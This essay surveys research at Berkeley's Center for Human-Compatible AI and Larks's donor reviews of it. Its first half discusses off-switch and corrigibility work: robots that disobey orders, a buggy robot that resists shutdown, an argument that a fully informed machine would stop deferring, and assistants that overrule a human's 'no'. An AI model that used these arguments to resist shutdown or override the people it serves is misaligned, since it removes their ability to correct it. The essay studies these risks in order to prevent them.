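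The researchers proved that a robot that uses its own judgement optimally never does worse on average than one that always obeys, provided its model is correct. The two do equally well only if the human never makes a mistake, so a designer who insists on strict obedience gives up some performance. As the robot that uses its own judgement learns, it comes to follow only orders that are good for the human. Its advantage is eventually largest with people who make many mistakes, although it takes longer to learn from them because their orders are poorer evidence of what they want.

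A robot with the wrong model of what people care about may obey too little or too much. In the simulations, the human normally cared about 10 features of each action, and the researchers gave some robots too few features and others too many. Robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. It is therefore safer to include too many features in a robot's model than too few.

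Milli and colleagues also found advantages in a cruder way of learning, in which the robot ignores its prior and assumes the human has whichever preferences make her orders most probable. For the kind of error-prone human they modelled, this robot acts the same even if it is wrong about how often she makes mistakes, whereas the theoretically optimal robot may not. It is also at least as likely as the optimal robot to obey her first order.

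This gave them a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless, and checks whether it would have followed each order if that order had been the first. If its model is right, it should nearly always find that it would have. If it often finds that it wouldn't have, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, the test helped robots with missing features and did not hurt the others' performance in the long run. Milli and colleagues wanted robots to "err on the side of obedience" at first, but eventually to decide for themselves when to obey.

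### A plus sign instead of a minus

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, pointed out that such a test works only if the rest of the program works correctly. In one of his examples, a human repeatedly chooses the better of two actions. A bug makes the robot treat the two as the same action, and it always performs the worse one when it tries to do either. The robot predicts the human's choices perfectly and passes the test, but it never performs the better action, even if that action is shutting down.

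His main example is a robot choosing between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The hidden parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty robot then calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both higher than the 1 from the safe action and the 0 from shutting down. The robot is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends, but nothing it could learn about θ would make it accept a shutdown order. There is a 5% chance that the bug is present and θ is 1, in which case the risky action loses 50 points. That is an average loss of 2.5 points, more than the human can expect to gain in all the other cases.

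Carey then tried some repairs:

- He made the robot obey any shutdown order, whatever it calculated. This worked as long as the robot had to pass through a state where the human could give the order. She could recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it did anything else, for an average of 0.9 points. When there was a way around that state, the faulty robot took it.
- He gave the robot a large reward for shutting down. Robots without the bug then shut down too, and nobody got any work out of them.
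- He made the reward for shutting down equal to what the robot would otherwise have expected to earn. The robot accepted shutdown if avoiding the switch cost it a little, but not if avoiding the switch earned it a little, for example because it could use the switch's parts for something else.

This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the robot's probabilities are correct. Carey's robot is certain of its formula, and the natural reply is that designers should make it uncertain. A robot that gave some probability to both signs could treat a shutdown order as evidence that it had the wrong one. Carey answered that designers would have to make the robot uncertain about everything that could matter, and no computer can reason over all possible worlds and values. In practice they would take shortcuts, and any of these could contain a mistake.

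He wanted a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could verify separately, that would work even if they had made large errors elsewhere, and that the machine would have no incentive to remove. He thought researchers could probably describe such a system within the assistance-game framework, but he didn't provide one. His argument for the module is convincing as engineering, because people most need an off switch when they have made a mistake elsewhere.

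### What happens when the machine has finished learning?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, supported Carey's research. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that uncertainty could make a machine corrigible at all. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a website for explaining such ideas, sets out the objection.

Suppose a machine has narrowed down what people want to two possible goals. A compromise between them would score 50 out of 100 whichever is right. If the machine shuts down, people will pursue the right goal themselves, less efficiently, and score 70. If these were its only options, the machine should let people shut it down. But it can also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal and score 100. Once it has learned everything it can from people, it has no reason to defer to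 them. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

The off-switch game leaves this option out, because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. Convincing the machine that it can't learn about the right goal by watching people doesn't help either, because it would then have no reason to think that their decisions reflect that goal, and so no reason to defer to them.

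The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) covers a disagreement between Russell and Yudkowsky over whether a machine would let itself be switched off. Its example is a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Once the machine has learned the colour by asking people, it has no further reason to defer to them.

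Russell thought this was a misunderstanding of the proposal. A machine could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers had given every goal except paperclips a probability of zero. He also pointed out that "keep observing" is an action. Under the rules of the off-switch game, the machine would propose it and wait, unless it knew that the human would agree. He saw no problem with observing if it was guaranteed to be harmless.

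Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops learning when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He expected that, under any learning rule people know how to write down, the machine's best guess at that point would be far from what people value. Someone might one day find a rule that gets human values right, but nobody would need to switch off a machine that followed it, and if the rule contained a mistake, people still couldn't switch the machine off.

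Russell's point about asking permission holds only while the machine is unsure whether staying on would be good for people. A machine that is sure of this gains nothing by asking, and the theorem implies that it loses by asking if people might wrongly refuse. His point about the prior is stronger. If the prior includes what people really want, and the machine interprets their behaviour correctly, a machine that stays on to learn more is probably serving them well.

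Russell added that a goal slightly different from the true one might still give people 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve unaided. This is true if the machine gets that close, but Yudkowsky worries that it won't. According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement depends on whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that people can't correct. If it could, uncertainty makes the machine cautious while it learns but doesn't protect people from a bad prior afterwards.

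### When the human can't see what the robot sees

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows, which is unlikely for the machines people worry about most. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the center, gives each player some private information.

In their main example, a robot has some code for deleting files from a computer. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. Only the robot knows whether the code is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and leaving the code unrun is worth 0. Running it is worth:

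| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always asks, the human can't tell which code it has. Her best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the robot instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, because she no longer turns down legacy code on version 1.0, where it works. So even with a perfectly rational human, the best plan is for the robot to act without asking her half the time.

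Garber and colleagues proved that the robot can always defer without losing anything if the human knows everything it knows, or if it can tell her everything it has seen. If the robot knows everything she knows, it never needs to defer. Giving the human more information can also make the robot defer less. In another version of the example, the human at first saw only the first digit of the version number, and the best plan was for the robot always to ask. When she could see the whole number, the average score rose from 1 to 1.33, but under the best plan the robot now ran one type of code without asking.

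Limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which adding one message to those the robot could send made it go from always deferring to almost never deferring.

Garber and colleagues objected to these plans even though they are the best ones by the human's own score. They argued that a score rarely captures everything a person cares about, so a robot that bypasses the person to raise the score may harm whatever the score omits. Their examples are small, and they left open how often such cases arise in real life.

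### What the theorem needs

The theorem shows that a machine can have a reason to accept shutdown even if nobody programmed it to value shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the theorem to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The statistician I. J. Good proved a well-known version of that result in 1967. Neth examined the conditions it requires and doubted that real machines would meet them.

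One condition is that the machine maximises expected value. Designers might prefer a more cautious machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, but such a machine sometimes has reason to avoid information because it could be misleading. The machine must also be certain that it will update its probabilities correctly. Exact updating is too hard to compute in general, so an advanced machine would probably know that it might make mistakes in updating. Neth showed that even a small doubt about this can make it rational to turn down free information.

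Deferring means following the human's answer as well as learning from it. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the answer the confident assistant hears doesn't reflect what the human wants, perhaps because it misheard her or she was lying. Deferring is then worth about 39.7, slightly less than the 40 from booking without asking. If the assistant could hear her answer and then decide for itself, it would book the hotel even after a no. The no would lower its estimate of the chance that she wanted the hotel to about 16%, but booking would still be worth about 2.8 on average, because she gains much more from a good booking than she loses from a bad one.

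Overruling her may be sensible if the robot's prior is reasonable, as with the toddler in the car. But the off-switch game appealed partly because designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly, since the robot would defer to people anyway. Once people can err or mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its prior, and Neth thought the right prior was probably as hard to specify as the right reward function.

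Neth accepted that a robot might still defer most of the time, but a single exception could cause permanent harm if the action is irreversible. He took an example from Russell's book, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A robot that was confident in the plan, and slightly doubtful that people would answer truthfully, could go ahead without asking. Researchers can prove that a robot would always ask only under strong assumptions, which real machines may not satisfy.

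## How did the center grow, and how did Larks judge its output?

In 2016 Russell planned for a larger center than the one he ended up running. He estimated it could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year, according to Open Philanthropy. He already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the American military research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. He had plans for most of that money, and he didn't intend to announce a center without a lot more.

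Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to support the center soon. It committed $5,555,550 over five years without waiting to hear whether Russell had won a National Science Foundation grant worth $7 million to $10 million. Its staff expected a center to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build careers in it. They were also studying how philanthropists had helped create other academic fields, and it seemed to them that successful efforts very often included funding new centers.

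### Grants and spending

When Open Philanthropy made the grant, it recorded a forecast with a 50% chance that in two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisers. Readers can check the first condition against financial figures in the yearly reviews by Larks, the pseudonymous author who compared AI safety organisations for donors.

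| Year | Spending | Budget for the next year | Reserves, in years of that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1.45 million | about $3 million | about 2 |
| 2019 | $2 million | $2.15 million | 2.2 |
| 2020 | $1.65 million | $2.2 million | 1.8 |

The center fell more than a quarter short of $2 million in 2018 and reached that amount a year late. The forecast required both conditions to hold, so on these figures it didn't come true. But the figures may be too low, because some of the center's support came through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate nonprofit. In November 2019 Open Philanthropy gave BERI $705,000 over two years for its work with the center, partly to pay for machine learning researchers BERI had hired. Open Philanthropy had also made grants to BERI in July 2017 and January 2019.

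Money doesn't seem to have been the main limit on the center's size. It spent a third less than its budget in 2019 and nearly a quarter less in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted its plans, and it always had enough money for around two years.

Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) describes another direct grant, made in November 2019, of $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs. A much larger renewal followed in January 2021, also for five years. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) lists it as $11,955,246, a figure from an April 2024 update. In June 2022 the three direct grants totaled just over $17.1 million, which implies that the renewal was originally about $11.36 million.

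Even the original amount averaged nearly $2.3 million a year, about twice the annual value of the 2016 grant and slightly more than the center's whole budget for 2021. But it was only a third of the $7 million a year that Russell once had in mind. Just after the center's first five years, Open Philanthropy gave BERI another $1,126,160, mainly to set up a computing cluster for the center.

### Students, interns and workshops

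The clearest headcount is from September 2020, when *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) listed 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliate faculty, 5 staff and around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers, roughly 25 of them PhD students. Russell gave no separate figure for postdocs and wrote only that there were "many" undergraduate researchers and interns. A record six new PhD students joined the center that autumn to work with him and Anca Dragan.

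Russell (2022) repeated the same headcount in the April 2022 *CHAI Progress Report*, so it isn't a new count. He reported that the center added eight graduate students, one postdoc and eight affiliates between July 2020 and December 2021. He wrote that six students had finished their PhDs and found jobs, although one of the six, Karthika Mohan, had been a postdoc. She became an assistant professor at Oregon State University.

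Students at the center could attend two weekly seminars, one technical and one interdisciplinary, and take or help teach its graduate courses. Russell and Dragan taught the first course in spring 2016, before the center opened. By 2020 Russell was teaching another with two philosophers and an economist. Graduate students also chose and supervised the interns, and those who did told the center that it helped their research as well as their management skills. Lawrence Chan had started as one of these interns. Open Philanthropy later gave BERI $500,000 over two years for interns' stipends, software and computing.

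The center's annual workshop grew from 30 people in 2017 to 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020, when it moved online. The 2021 workshop, also online, drew slightly more. A little over half of the 2020 participants said the workshop had led them to significantly change their work. That is a high share, but the organisers chose participants largely on the recommendation of past participants, and most were already interested in the subject.

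By 2020 the center had branches at Michigan and Cornell, and people connected with it worked at several other universities. Tom Griffiths, one of the original investigators, was at Princeton. Jaime Fernández Fisac, who became interested in the subject through Russell's 2016 course, also became a professor there. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of the assistance-game and off-switch papers, went to MIT. As far as Russell knew, Hadfield-Menell was the first person a major university had hired as a professor after a job talk focused on the risks of misaligned AI and the center's alternative to the standard model. Rohin Shah went to the AI company DeepMind.

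### How Larks compared organisations

Larks started the reviews in 2016 because nobody else seemed to be comparing AI safety organisations for donors. Larks likened the job to that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, or of a stock analyst. For each review, Larks read the papers each organisation had published that year, judged how much they contributed, and weighed this against the organisation's budget. Larks gave a paper more credit if nobody else was likely to have written it, and gave most of the credit for a joint paper to the first author's organisation.

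Larks had no common unit for measuring output, such as the years of life a health charity saves, so the comparison depended on judgement. Larks admitted in several reviews to having once again failed to reduce the choice to a science.

Larks largely left out talks, media work and policy advice for two reasons. Interest in AI safety was growing quickly, and it was hard to know whom to credit. Larks also thought that progress depended on persuading AI researchers, that good technical papers were the way to do it, and that lobbying the public for regulation would probably do harm by turning researchers against the cause.

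The method suited the center well in one respect. Russell wanted the center's ideas to become normal in mainstream AI rather than stay inside what he called a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community", so the center sent most of its papers to the most selective general conferences on AI, machine learning and robotics. The method suited the center less well in other ways, since Russell also spent much of his time addressing the public and advising governments.

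Larks had conflicts of interest in judging the center. In the 2017 and 2018 reviews, Larks disclosed friendships with people there, and in 2018 Larks showed the center a draft of the section about it. Larks also had friends at most of the rival organisations and had once been an intern at MIRI. By 2021 Larks had more conflicts and couldn't disclose all of them, so Larks advised readers of that year's review to assume a possible conflict with every organisation in it. But Larks explained the reasoning behind each judgement, so readers could check it against the papers.

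### 2016 to 2018: from too new to judge to a donation

In 2016 the center was four months old, and every paper on its website had been written before it was founded. Larks expected it to do good work but saw no reason to donate. It already had over $5 million, and Larks thought more money was unlikely to help if it couldn't produce substantial research with that.

Larks preferred two papers by Owain Evans and colleagues on learning what people value to the assistance-game paper, because those two didn't assume that a machine could directly observe how good an outcome was. Larks seems to have misread the assistance-game paper, since the robot in an assistance game never observes the reward. That year Larks donated to MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and gave a smaller amount to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

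The 2017 review was short because the center wasn't looking for money. Larks called the center's research good and its team promising, and found the off-switch and obedience papers thoughtful. But neither paper persuaded Larks that a machine that learns values would "naturally" be corrigible, at least not strongly enough for people's needs. Larks also doubted Ryan Carey's reply, because a robot that expects its human to make very few mistakes should treat a shutdown order as strong evidence, and Carey's robot seemed to ignore it. Larks donated mainly to MIRI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

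Larks first reviewed the center in detail in 2018, was impressed by the quality and volume of its work, and gave it some money. Drawbacks at two other organizations also helped the center's case. MIRI had decided to keep most of its research private, so Larks, who had supported it for years, no longer felt able to donate in good faith. The Future of Humanity Institute needed the money for a researcher's whole contract before hiring, which made research there more expensive to fund. The center's reserves counted against it, because it had about two years' worth and Larks generally thought one was enough.

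Larks considered the center's work closer to ordinary machine learning than MIRI's mathematics was. One paper, for example, applied inverse reinforcement learning to an Atari video game. Larks liked the choice of a game because AI researchers admire success at games, and a safety method that works there without much loss of performance might win them over. The value of this work depended on whether advanced AI would develop from the machine learning of the day, and Larks wasn't sure how to weigh it against MIRI's more direct study of superintelligence.

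In the 2018 review, Larks also praised Shah's *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly email that summarised new work on AI alignment and gave opinions on it. By September 2020 it had more than 1,700 subscribers, a team of 12 and a Mandarin edition, and had summarised almost 1,500 papers. Larks, who spent weeks each year on a similar task, didn't know how Shah kept up.

### 2019: learning from people who make mistakes

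In the 2019 review, Larks described the center's output as very large and thought the center engaged with academia better than many other organisations did. Larks gave *Human Compatible* only a few sentences, calling it an introduction for the intelligent layman, with good framing and style.

Several of the papers dealt with a problem Russell had raised in the book, that people don't always act in line with what they want. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had argued in 2018 that a machine can't work out both a person's preferences and their irrationality from behaviour alone, because any behaviour fits any preferences if the machine can assume the right mistakes. For example, Russell's losing chess player might want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. Shah and colleagues replied in 2019 that a machine could often learn both in practice if it assumed that people were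 close to rational. Larks thought the paper was excellent but didn't really understand why the method had worked in its simulations. Larks also thought that people are often most irrational about important things, such as love, which makes the assumption least safe where it matters most.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Micah Carroll, Shah and colleagues studied how AI agents coordinate with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen and score points by cooking and delivering soup. They used five kitchen layouts and trained some agents by having them play alongside copies of themselves. In a competitive game such as chess, this method produces very strong players, and a human opponent's mistakes only make winning easier. In a shared kitchen, an agent trained this way learns to work with a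 partner that acts as it would, so it coordinates badly when a person does something else.

The researchers trained other agents alongside a program that imitated recorded human players. These agents worked better with people than the self-trained ones did. The result supports one of the center's main claims, that to help people, a machine needs a model of how they actually behave. But the model in this study only imitated players' moves in a small game, and everyone knew the goal from the start, so the agents didn't have to learn what people wanted.

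Larks also noted that Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, had recommended the center. The recommendation is some evidence in the center's favour, but Founders Pledge, Open Philanthropy and Larks all came from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Their favourable opinions are therefore weaker evidence than those of three evaluators with different starting points would be.

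### 2020 and 2021: a center with several agendas

By 2020 the center was publishing so much that Larks covered only a sample. Larks's review quoted a count by the researchers Riedel and Deibel in which the center ranked second in citations in technical AI safety for 2016 to 2020, with MIRI third. Larks also saw a drawback in the academic setting, because some of the center's research had little to do with existential risk.

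The sample included *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), a long report by Andrew Critch, a research scientist at the center, and David Krueger. It examines how 29 areas of AI research bear on the risk of human extinction. Its central concept is "prepotent" AI, meaning AI that people can't control. Such AI could be an existential threat even if it were well short of superintelligence, so the danger might arrive earlier than many people expected. Critch and Krueger suggested that perhaps nobody should ever build it, even to defend against other AI.

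ARCHES also departed from the center's usual picture of one human and one robot. Critch and Krueger thought companies had a commercial reason to make a single machine serve its user, and would probably solve much of that problem themselves. They worried more about many systems, built by different organisations for different people, interacting in ways that nobody had analysed. Russell took up these interactions as a significant part of the center's future research.

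In a separate essay that year, Critch went further and rated value learning, the subject on which Russell had founded the center, as not very useful for reducing existential risk. Larks, who had long considered value learning one of the core areas, found the essay detailed and sophisticated but too trusting of work on nearer-term issues such as fairness.

Larks and Russell differed over the new edition of Russell's textbook. Russell was proud that a book used at almost 1,500 universities now explained the risks of the standard model and most of the center's technical ideas. Larks, commenting only on the chapter on ethics and safety, found that it dealt mainly with issues such as discrimination and didn't really explain why alignment was so important. Both could be right, since Russell was describing the whole book.

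After the last review, in 2021, a reader questioned Larks's mild preference for organisations outside the San Francisco Bay Area, an area that seemed to Larks expensive and badly run. Larks replied that for a center like Russell's, the direct evidence from its research made location almost irrelevant.

### What a count of papers misses

The center's researchers published 54 papers in the 18 months to December 2021, according to Russell. His list ranges from work on assistance games to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, a test of language models' general knowledge that became a standard way for companies to compare their models. It's hard to tell from the total how much of the work made AI safer.

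It also gives every paper the same weight. In 2020 Adam Gleave and colleagues showed that AI players which seemed robust in other tests could fail badly against an opponent trained to exploit them. The center's researchers later used the same approach against Go programs that were better than any human. Russell (2023) wrote in *Progress Report* that they won with a "silly strategy" that no human player would fall for. Their wins are unusually clear evidence that a system can perform superbly and still have a serious hidden weakness.

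The biggest omission from Larks's method is training, one of Open Philanthropy's main reasons for funding the center. Larks called Shah's move to DeepMind unfortunate for the center but probably fortunate for the world. The papers that Shah and Hadfield-Menell went on to lead elsewhere would count for their new employers, so a center that trains people well and sends them to other institutions can look less productive than one that keeps them.

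Russell tried to measure this influence by looking at former students' papers. He counted 33 of the 44 papers that Dorsa Sadigh had written since July 2016, and 12 of Fisac's 21, as directly related to the center's goals. But Sadigh had done her PhD in another Berkeley lab and had come to the center through a collaboration with Dragan. She might have chosen similar topics anyway. Russell also reported that more applicants to Berkeley's AI lab were mentioning the center, but he gave no numbers.
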